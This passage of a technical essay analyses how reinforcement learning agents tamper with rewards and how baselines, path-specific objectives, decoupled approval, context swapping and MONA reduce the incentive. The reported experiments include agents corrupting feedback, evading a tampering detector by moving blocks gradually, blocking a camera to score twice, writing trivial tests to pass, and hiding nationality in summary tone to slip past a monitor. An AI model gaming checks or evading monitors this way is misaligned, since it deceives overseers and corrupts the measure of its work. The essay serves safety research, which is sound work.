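The safe policy in the third row gives the right result because it already contains the correction. Someone has to know that the user's tile leads to a better rule and the weight tiles do not. The designer of a small grid knows this, but for a large system, knowing it may be the difficult part of the problem.

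### What side-effect research adds

Researchers who study side effects have argued about baselines for similar reasons. Their aim is to stop an agent from disrupting its surroundings, for example by breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the distance d between the new state and a baseline state s′:

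$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\ s'_{t+1})$$

Three possible baselines are the starting state, the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start (inaction), and the state that would have resulted from doing nothing for just the last step (stepwise inaction).

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for every change, including those it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal elsewhere. Under two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. The inaction baseline avoids this problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With several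 versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevented both behaviours.

Neither behaviour carries over directly to a path-specific objective, because such an objective has no penalty for distance from the baseline. Two other problems from this debate do carry over.

Inaction may be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does not count as a side effect when the comparison is a crash. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that neither inaction baseline always represents a safe policy. An unsafe baseline can still be defensible for measuring side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that its baseline represents what happens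 by default and filters out harm the agent did not cause, and a bad default does not change who caused that harm.

A baseline for the scoring rule must meet a stricter standard, because the agent will optimise whatever rule the baseline supplies. The agent is not to blame for the rock weight of +1, but that is no reason for it to pursue rocks. A default that works for assigning blame may therefore be a poor source of goals. This is why Everitt and colleagues ask for a safe policy, though *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* acknowledges that how to set the baseline is often not obvious and leaves the choice to later work.

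The other problem is that an action's effects can be delayed. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Under a simple stepwise baseline, the vase is still whole when the designer compares the states after the action. By the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too, so the agent is never penalised. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating inaction forwards from both states and comparing what follows. This fix would not help a path-specific objective, which ignores the agent's effect on the delicate state instead of penalising it.

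### Refreshing the baseline

Any baseline that is reset to the present state will include earlier damage in this way. Suppose the agent on the grid has visited the user and has the correct weights, then stumbles onto the tile for the rock weight, flipping it from −1 to +1. A current-reward-function agent that ignores future changes had no incentive to cause this, but at its next decision the flipped weight is part of its current reward function. It starts gathering rocks and has no reason to flip the weight back.

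The policy and state baselines of Farquhar and colleagues have the same weakness, since both start from the present delicate state z_t. Their fixed baseline is ambiguous because the formula uses the present value, while the recommender experiment uses the value at the start of training. These values are identical at the first decision but can differ greatly after a thousand. Keeping the initial value would protect the agent from the flipped weight but would also prevent it from ever adopting a correction.

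When the delicate state is a person's preferences, the ones they held before the system started can already be a problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers a user, Bob, who is already a conspiracy theorist when a recommender learns what he likes. If the system keeps using those initial preferences, its best policy is to go on showing Bob conspiracies, and to draw him back in if he loses interest by chance. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because he may ask for more of the same each time.

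The paper also examines an objective that evaluates each step with the preferences the person would have had by then without the system:

$$\sum_{t} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Using it as the baseline allows for preferences that mature by themselves. But it gives no credit for improvements in a person's preferences that depend on the system, even though such improvements may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

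A counterfactual baseline that runs from the start of the episode is unaffected by the flipped weight, because the accident does not happen under π_safe. For the same reason, it can miss a real correction. Suppose pushing a diamond sometimes cracks it, and the user sees this happen and changes the rule to penalise pushing. If the safe policy is to stand beside the user, an agent following it pushes no diamonds, none crack, and the user never changes the rule. The actual agent therefore keeps pushing diamonds under the old rule, even though the real rule now penalises pushing.

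| Event | Present rule, refreshed at each step | Rule under a safe policy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| The agent flips a weight by accident | Agent adopts the damaged rule | Agent ignores it |
| The user makes a correction that would also happen under the safe policy | Agent adopts it once it happens | Agent anticipates it |
| The user reacts to something only the agent's real behaviour causes | Agent adopts the correction | Agent may ignore it |

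Both failures come from how each baseline treats changes that happen only in the real run. The refreshed baseline includes all of them, and the counterfactual baseline includes none. Neither can separate corruption from correction, because a corruption and a correction may both reach the rule as a new setting that would not have existed under the default.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say a policy counterfactual, which leaves out real changes, is not useful if people need control over the agent in the real world. Their alternative bases the reward on auxiliary events that the agent cannot influence or distinguish from the real event. For the concert robot, these are the results of ID checks that human staff carry out on a random 1% of customers. Armstrong and colleagues see a similar tension in uninfluenceable learning, because an agent can almost certainly rig a learning process that people can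 modify while it runs. Designers therefore have to settle much of the process in advance.

Everitt and colleagues propose a combined approach in which the agent uses uninfluenceable learning to anticipate corrections but ignores the possibility that someone will later replace the learning process itself. It then has no reason to resist a replacement. If the learning causes problems, the user can switch to a process that always returns the rule currently in force, and the agent becomes a current-reward-function agent that ignores future changes. This gives the user real control again but brings back the weakness of the refreshed baseline, because from then on the agent follows whatever rule is in place, however it got there.

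## When path-specific effects can be learned from data

Each baseline in the previous section requires a reward that no real episode produces, because the work comes from one action and the scoring rule from another. A designer without a complete structural causal model may be unable to calculate this reward, even with unlimited data and perfect experiments. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions together leave only one possible value for it.

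### Two models that every experiment confuses

An experiment can show how often each action leads to a given result, but not how the results of two actions match up case by case, because each case gets only one action. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates this with two small models. In both, the action and a noise term with three equally likely values determine whether a variable is 0 or 1.

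| Noise value | Model 1, default action | Model 1, other action | Model 2, default action | Model 2, other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, the variable equals 1 with probability 2/3 under the default action and 1/3 under the other action, so every experiment gives the same results in both. But switching actions always changes the variable in model 1, and changes it only a third of the time in model 2.

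Avin and colleagues then add an outcome and compute a path-specific effect. They use the variable's value under one action along one path and its value under the other action along a second path. The outcome is then always 1 in model 1, but is 0 one time in six in model 2. No experiment on the original system could show which result is right.

### The recanting witness criterion

Only some path-specific effects require values to be matched in this way, and the graph shows which. Avin and colleagues look for a variable, other than the action, that meets three conditions:

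- A path of kept edges leads from the action to the variable.
- A path of kept edges leads from the variable to the outcome.
- Another directed path from the variable to the outcome includes a cut edge.

They call this variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. It takes its value under the new action along one path and its default value along the other. Experiments can identify the effect if the graph contains no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent. If the graph does contain one, experiments cannot identify the effect in general, although it is still identifiable in linear models.

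Farquhar and colleagues reverse the condition when they cite this theorem, saying that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is no such variable. This appears to be a slip, because they then name the first robust state as such a variable and correctly conclude that effects over several steps are not identifiable from experiments. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition correctly.

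Avin and colleagues' main example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose researchers want AZT's effect on survival without the part that passes through antibiotics. They can't learn this from data because pneumonia is a recanting witness. It affects survival directly, which they want to count, and also through antibiotics, which they want to leave out. They can leave out the part that passes through painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

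Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one in which all the cut edges start at the action. In the one-step diagram of tampering, the designer cuts only the edge from action to scoring rule, so there is no witness. The advertising study had the same structure, with one edge from the ad to its slot on the page. Over several steps, the designer also has to cut edges from the work to the rule, which don't start at the action.

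### Good work that changes the scoring rule

Suppose a coding agent writes a program of quality Q at step one. A reviewer then looks at the program and sets a weight W to 1 + 2Q, and at step two the agent receives a reward of Q times W. The designer wants to reward the agent for quality but not for making the reviewer more generous, so the designer cuts the edge from quality to weight. Quality is then a recanting witness, because it affects the reward both directly and through the weight.

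The agent can choose among three methods, and the standard method is the default. The scores below leave out the default return, which is the same for every method.

| Method | Quality | Ordinary expected reward | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 on half of tasks, 0 on the rest | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New | 1 on half of tasks, 0 on the rest | 1.5 | Between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Partial | 0.5 on every task | 1 | 1 |

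The new method's score depends on which tasks it solves. If it solves the same half as the standard method, every program it gets right has a default weight of 3, and its score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it solves the other half, every program it gets right has a default weight of 1, and its score is 0.5. The agent should prefer the new method to the partial method only in the first case.

Adapted to this example, Avin and colleagues' formula shows what is missing:

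$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{q,\,q',\,w} \mathbb{E}[R_{q,w}]\; P(W_{q'} = w)\; P(Q_a = q,\ Q_{\bar a} = q')$$

The first factor is the reward for a program of quality q at weight w, and the second is the chance that the reviewer responds to quality q′ with weight w. Experiments can measure both. The third is the chance that the same task would yield a program of quality q under method a and q′ under the default. If each task can be attempted only once, experiments can measure how often each method succeeds but not how often both would succeed on the same task.

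Recording more about the tasks can help. If the programming language predicts which tasks each method solves, the designer can compute the score separately for each language. Leaving the program out of the diagram would remove the witness, but it does not help. The noise terms for the weight and the reward would no longer be independent, because whatever makes a task hard would affect both the weight and the reward.

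The problem also depends on how the reward combines its inputs. If the reward were Q + W, the new method would score 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 whichever half it solved, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts match up. A long episode can therefore contain many rewards that don't cause the problem. It arises when a single reward multiplies the work by a rule that the same work has influenced, or combines the two in some other non-additive way.

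### Assuming how the two worlds are related

One way to get a single score is to assume how results under the two actions are related. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) reviews several such assumptions. Rank preservation means that a task that goes better than another under one method also goes better under the other. In the example, the new method would then solve the same half of the tasks as the standard one and score 1.5. If success under one method is independent of success under the other, the new method scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. The experimental data fit both assumptions equally well.

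Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, rely on a related assumption, noise monotonicity. Roughly, it means that increasing a noise term pushes a variable in the same direction whatever the values of the variable's other causes. They point out that a model satisfying this assumption can reproduce any Markov decision process, so the assumption restricts only the counterfactuals. This makes it convenient, but also impossible to test with ordinary data from the process.

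They apply the method to a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment failed. They estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden an AI assistant's recommendation at step 10. They attribute 45.6% of the override's effect to later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's state. These figures could change under a different assumption about the noise, even if the simulator's transition probabilities stayed the same.

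Even without a recanting witness, identifying a path-specific effect requires an assumption that no ordinary experiment can check. Let M be the mediator and Y the outcome. The usual assumption is cross-world independence, which requires Y under action a, with M set to any value m, to be independent of the value M would have had under a different action ā. Independent noise terms guarantee this when there is no recanting witness, but the noise terms may not be independent in practice.

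Andrews and Didelez describe how the condition could fail in a study of knee replacement, walking speed and quality of life. In their example, a gene damages natural knees, so it slows walking only in people who have not had surgery. The gene also worsens surgical scars, so it lowers quality of life only in people who have had surgery. It does not distort the relationship between walking speed and quality of life within either group. But the natural direct effect concerns people who have had surgery and walk as they would have without it, and for them the gene affects both walking speed and quality of life.

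Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of this example. In one of the worst cases with a yes-or-no outcome, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the standard formula gave −0.017, an error of almost 70%. Bounds that don't assume cross-world independence ran from −0.424 to 0.566, so they don't show whether surgery helps or harms along this path.

Bounds avoid the untestable assumption but may be too wide to rank the actions. In the coding example, they place the new method's score between 0.5 and 1.5. A cautious designer could train on the lower bound, but the new method would then rank below the partial method, whose score is known to be 1, even if the new method's true score is 1.5. In long episodes, the bounds may also widen with each step at which the work influences the rule.

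Another option is to choose different paths. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) defines an effect that runs from the action directly to a later mediator and on to the outcome. The earlier mediator, the potential witness, keeps its default value, so the effect never requires it to take two values. Under this approach, the coding agent would get no credit for the quality of its program, which would defeat the purpose of training it.

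### Splitting the action or drawing the rule at random

Separable effects, which Robins and Richardson proposed, replace the two worlds with a single experiment. The researcher splits the action into components that work along different paths and sets each one separately, as in the example of the nicotine-free cigarette. This works well for some kinds of tampering. If a coding agent submits one set of edits to both its program and the file used to grade it, the designer can apply only the edits to the program and score the result.

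The reviewer's weight is harder to deal with because it responds to the program itself. Any edit that improves the program also affects the weight, so there is no separate component to discard. Andrews and Didelez note that separable effects need redefining for a variable like this, because someone has to decide which component affects it. Splitting an action therefore works for cuts at the action, the same cuts that Avin and colleagues found identifiable.

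Interventional effects instead change the definition by setting the mediator to a random draw from its distribution under the default, rather than to the value it would have had in the same case. In the coding example, the default weight is 3 on half of tasks and 1 on the rest, so a draw averages 2 and the new method scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. This matches the score under independence, but it follows from the definition, without any assumption about which tasks the method solves.

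The drawback is that the score no longer describes any particular task. When its weight is drawn at random, the standard method also scores 1 rather than the 1.5 it really earns, because the random draw breaks the link between good programs and high weights. Andrews and Didelez warn that, for this reason, interventional direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. They advise choosing the effect that suits the research question, because no definition is best in general.

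This trade-off is often acceptable for training. The drawn weight doesn't depend on the action, so the agent can't gain by influencing the reviewer. The designer needs only the reward for each combination of quality and weight, and the distribution of weights under the default. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues' policy and state baselines already draw the substituted value from a distribution, so the agent is training on an interventional effect unless the simulator reuses the same noise in both runs.

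Researchers have recently extended these effects to long sequences of decisions. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied phone notifications meant to improve the mood of medical interns, either directly or by encouraging exercise and sleep. They split the average effect of a notification policy into immediate and delayed effects, and split each of those into a direct part and a part that went through the mediator. Both delayed effects were significant and made up most of the total, while neither immediate effect was significant. An analysis of single steps would have missed most of the policy's influence, and the same could happen with an agent whose change to a scoring rule raises its score later.

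Ge and colleagues can identify all four effects because they draw the mediator from its distribution given the current state. That state already reflects earlier actions. Using it this way is fine for measuring effects but could be a mistake in training. If the designer drew the reviewer's weight based on the quality of the agent's program, the agent would once again benefit from pleasing the reviewer. The draw should depend only on facts settled before the action.

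A changed scoring rule may also persist from one step to the next. *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2023) allows for this by letting mediators depend on earlier mediators and rewards. It describes nonlinear versions as possible but harder to evaluate, and a reward that multiplies quality by weight is nonlinear.

Statisticians have proposed other definitions that avoid the witness problem. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) defines effects that are identifiable even when a witness is present, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies effects that use a random stand-in for the witness on some paths. A designer who adopted either definition would be training on a different quantity from Pearl's and would need to check separately how it affects incentives.

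### What a simulator can settle

A simulator can run the same task under two methods with the same noise, which gives the missing joint probability directly. Medical trials can rarely do this. When the real environment is software, the designer may not need a separate simulator, because they can restore a saved copy of the task and try the other method to see whether both solve it.

If the simulator represents people or other things that cannot be reset, its result depends on how the programmer wrote it. Suppose it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each task, and the standard method succeeds when u is below 0.5. The programmer could make the new method succeed either when u is below 0.5 or when u is above 0.5. Both versions reproduce the observed success rate of one half, but the new method scores 1.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A programmer could easily make this choice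 without realising that it matters.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes two questions that are both called "counterfactual". The first is what would happen if someone deployed a different policy, which can be answered from data under suitable assumptions. The second is what would have happened in a particular episode under a different action, which can be answered only with a fully specified structural causal model. Pearl's path-specific effects generally belong to the second kind, and they can be computed in a simulator because it supplies that model.

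An inaccurate simulator may still remove the incentive to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will sometimes be wrong, but point out that every estimate removes the control incentive because the substituted values do not depend on the action. Both versions of the coding simulator have this property. An error about which tasks the new method solves could make the agent choose a worse method, but it would not reward the agent for influencing the reviewer. A designer who mainly wants to prevent tampering can therefore tolerate errors that would be serious in a medical study. This argument assumes that the simulator correctly predicts the reward for combinations of work and rule that never occur together.

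### The longsword and the mace

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) question that assumption. They were responding to Carey and colleagues' proposal that a recommender system should choose posts by predicting what users would have clicked if their opinions had not changed. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a game company that sells weapons to players. Its system matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides that the weapon made the difference, and buys it.

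To remove the incentive, the designer has the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons and their knowledge of how to play after the match. In one version of the game, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that costs more but works the same way. Players learn that swords are useful from either match, but only the flashy sword distorts their ranking. Every match against a longsword therefore produces the combination the prediction requires, a player with sword skills and the original ranking. The system learns from these matches that such players buy the cheaper sword, which removes its incentive to show them the expensive one.

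In another version, the expensive weapon is a mace, which is as good as the longsword but takes different skills. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's skills after the match | Ranking used | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Longsword, 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Distorted in favour of the mace | Mace, 20 |
| Mace, with the ranking path cut | Mace | Original | Never observed |

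Two models fit the observed matches perfectly. In the first, players buy the weapon they rank highest, so restoring the original ranking reduces the predicted purchase to 5, as the designer intended. In the second, players buy the weapon they know how to use, so the prediction stays at 20 and the system keeps pushing the mace. A learning system might learn the second model because skill is a perfect proxy for ranking in all its data. The second model could also be true, in which case the system's gain would come through player skill, a path that the designer chose to keep.

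Real data would contain a few exceptions, but these can mislead too. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who learns to use the mace, never notices how powerful it is, and buys it for its looks. If the artist is the only player in the data with mace skills and an undistorted ranking, the system will treat every player as if they had the artist's tastes.

The example violates positivity, the requirement that every combination the calculation uses has a nonzero probability of occurring. Ge and colleagues list positivity among the conditions for their result. Even if cross-world independence holds, the formula needs the average purchase of players with mace skills and the original ranking, and there are no such players. The example as told has no recanting witness, because the choice of opponent affects skill and ranking separately. If skill also influenced the ranking, it would be a recanting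 witness, adding a second problem to the positivity failure.

More matches of the same kind would not help. Drawing the ranking at random would not help either, since the designer would still need to know what a player with mace skills and the original ranking buys. The company could create the missing combination by experiment, for example by telling some players after the match that the two weapons are equally good. It could also cut the path through skill, so that both variables take their default values, but then the system would get no credit for anything players learn. Armstrong and Gorman suggest basing the counterfactual on a random future event, which is independent of everything the system does now.

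A simulator overcomes the objection only if it contains information that the matches do not. One fitted to the same matches would have to extrapolate to players with the missing combination, and its predictions might be wrong. The theorem that cutting the path removes the control incentive still holds for the correct model, but the agent would be optimising a learned model that uses skill as a proxy for ranking. In the discussion of the post, a researcher behind the incentives work replied that an agent without a control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman's side answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating that variable on purpose.

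How much this matters for reward tampering depends on what produces the reward. If the scoring rule is a program, the designer can save a copy and run it on any work the agent produces, even if that rule and that work would never have occurred together. A saved copy of a learned reward model can also score any work, although its scores may be unreliable on work unlike its training data. If the reward comes from a person, the designer can't save a copy of that person's earlier standards, and has to predict how they would have judged the later work. The agent may then again gain from changing the person's standards, if the predictor has learned to use some feature of the work as a proxy for those standards.

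## Training methods that cut paths without a causal simulator

Developers of large models rarely have a simulator that can show what the scoring rule would have been if the agent had acted differently. They train on feedback from real or test environments instead. Some practical methods still remove some of the same paths by changing which feedback counts towards which decision. Farquhar and colleagues interpret two of these methods, decoupled approval and context swapping, as rough versions of a path-specific objective.

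### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train an agent on a supervisor's approval of its actions instead of a reward for outcomes. The supervisor's rating already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can be trained myopically, to choose the action with the highest rating and ignore all later feedback.

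Myopia alone doesn't prevent tampering, because the rating reaches the agent through machinery that its action may disturb. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, and the environment moves to state s′. The agent then observes

$$\tilde d = \delta(s, a) + c(s'),$$

where δ is the supervisor's real approval and c(s′) is the corruption, the amount by which any tampering has shifted the rating. An action that leads to a large c can win even if the supervisor dislikes it.

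Decoupled approval changes one step of this procedure. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, a, and asks the supervisor about the second, k. The rating of k may still be corrupted by what a did, but the agent uses it only to adjust the probability of choosing k:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c(s')\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

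Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and η for the size of the update. The gradient points in the direction that makes k more likely.

An example from the paper's appendix has two actions, a good one and tampering. The supervisor rates the good action 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating that arrives. Suppose the agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| What the supervisor rates | Average rating of the good action | Average rating of tampering |
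|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With separate draws, tampering raises both averages by 5, and the good action keeps its lead of 1. In general, because a and k are independent, the corruption adds E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] to the expected update. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. On average, the policy therefore moves as it would with uncorrupted ratings, although individual updates still contain the corruption as noise.

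The method cuts the edge from an action to the corruption of its own rating, and substitutes the corruption caused by another sample from the same policy. This is therefore an own-policy baseline, which allowed a bad policy to sustain itself in the barging example. Here, however, the substituted corruption is the same for every action being evaluated, so it cancels out when the actions are compared.

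This depends on the assumption that tampering shifts all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action raises only its own ratings. Suppose tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering and nothing to other ratings, and the agent tampers with probability p. Tampering then has an average rating of 10p, which exceeds the good action's rating of 1 when p is above 0.1. The agent would therefore learn the good action only if it rarely tampers at the start of training. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that the method could work under weaker assumptions if such actions are rare enough.

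Decoupling can also fail because the learning algorithm responds to correlations that remain after the causal path is cut. The paper's Q-learning version keeps a running estimate of each action's rating. At any one moment, it draws the action it takes and the action it queries independently, but its policy changes during training. When the policy makes tampering likely, both draws are usually tampering, so most ratings of tampering arrive while the corruption is present. The policy is a common cause of the query and the corruption, so the two become correlated even though neither affects the other. The algorithm corrects for this by making larger updates for actions it seldom queries. Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action example 100 times with each method. In 98% of runs with the correction, the good action had the higher estimate more than 80% of the time. The same was true in 15% of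 runs without the correction and in none when the supervisor rated the action taken.

The main experiment used a simulated 3D room in which an agent collected apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The distance between two blocks in the same room encoded the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing or throwing a block. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

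| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval matched that rate, and its Q-learning version had a rate of 12%, compared with 26% without decoupling. In a separate test on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, the decoupled agent reached at least 80% of the approver's return in every case, while the agent rated on its own actions did so in 35% of cases.

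Most of the improvement in the apple task came from myopia, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. The myopic agent used the blocks only when they lay on its route to the apples, and decoupling removed its incentive to use them even then. The detector was much less effective. It had caught every tampering episode from a previously unseen ordinary agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

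These results show what happens when good approval is available, but not how to get it. The "supervisor" was a network the researchers had trained on the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term value of actions the agent never took.

### Context swapping

Myopia is also hard to guarantee. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that optimise only their present reward, and found that a second layer of training can still favour those that influence their later environment. Their example was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has made its own environment easier scores well and gets copied, even though its own updates never rewarded it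 for doing so.

They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it means the learner is giving up present reward to improve its own future conditions. The myopic learners almost never cooperated without population-based training, but they often did with it, especially in large populations.

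Context swapping places each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This cuts the path from a learner's action, through the state it leaves behind, to its own next reward, which now depends on the state another learner left. In most conditions, swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without population-based training. But with only ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

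Swapping agents between environments also removed a correlation like the one in decoupled approval. A Q-learning agent usually repeats its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly follow earlier cooperation and appear more rewarding than they are. Without swapping, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time from a starting point chosen to make this possible. None did with swapping, because another agent had made the previous move in each environment.

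Farquhar and colleagues point out that swapping only weakens the incentive, because learners eventually return to environments they have influenced. With ten learners and ten copies of the environment, each learner returns to the same copy after ten steps. Any change that lasts that long, such as a shift in a user's opinions, can still raise the reward of the learner that caused it. Krueger and colleagues recommend using more learners than there are steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner revisits an environment within a round. But a learner that survives several rounds can still benefit from changes it made earlier.

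The replacement state is also a poor baseline because it doesn't start from the learner's present situation. The copies start out the same but diverge during training, so a learner may be moved into an environment that requires quite different behaviour. Krueger and colleagues give this as a reason swapping did not reduce the drift in users' interests in their recommender simulation.

### MONA: immediate reward plus a forecast

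MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It accepts myopia as the way to cut paths and then tries to restore the foresight that myopia removes. An action's score is the sum of two rewards that the agent receives for the present step:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

Training scores each action using its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what actually happens, and training never passes later rewards back to the present action.

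This cuts every path that runs through later states, including those the designer considers legitimate. The designer therefore doesn't have to identify or simulate the delicate state, but the overseer has to supply the value of all good work whose benefits come later.

In the earlier example of two reports, the overseer's forecast can replace the baseline. If the overseer forecasts the second report's quality, the careful report scores 2.8 and the flashy one 2, just as they did when the baseline fixed the reader's leniency. If the overseer instead forecasts the reward that the charmed reader will give, the flashy report scores 3 and wins. *MONA* describes a similar risk for an overseer who relies on a prediction market. The traders may foresee that a hidden trick will earn a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

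#### The camera and the boxes

The paper's test of sensor tampering, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row faces the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends after 50 steps or as soon as the camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but if it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both into the hole and collect the reward twice.

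The extra reward comes through the path action → camera's view → episode continues → second box → reward. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so a myopic agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

To simulate the overseer, the researchers defined an ideal reward of +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, computed the best policy for it, and used the value of each resulting state under that policy as the forecast. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to 50. With a perfect forecast, the one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the forecast, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons did the task well without tampering. With no forecast, agents also needed a longer horizon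 to do the task, but they tampered less than agents with a very noisy forecast.

In a harder version, where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without tampering. A designer can't rely on this margin, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest way to tamper takes.

The paper repeated the experiment with a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data that the original researchers had released:

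| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect forecast | 0.0% | 99.9% |

A myopic agent might avoid blocking the camera only because it never discovers the trick. To test this, the original researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA removes the reward for the trick as well as making it harder to find.

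Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with a learned one. One model predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to tampering, and the difference between the two predictions served as the approval. The best calibrated run never tampered, but it delivered a single box as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had a single run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to tamper, and Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach it anything. It is therefore unclear whether MONA works with an imperfect learned overseer.

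#### Language models

*MONA* also reports two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, each with two steps. In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward if the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, with a list already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

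In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were more negative for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

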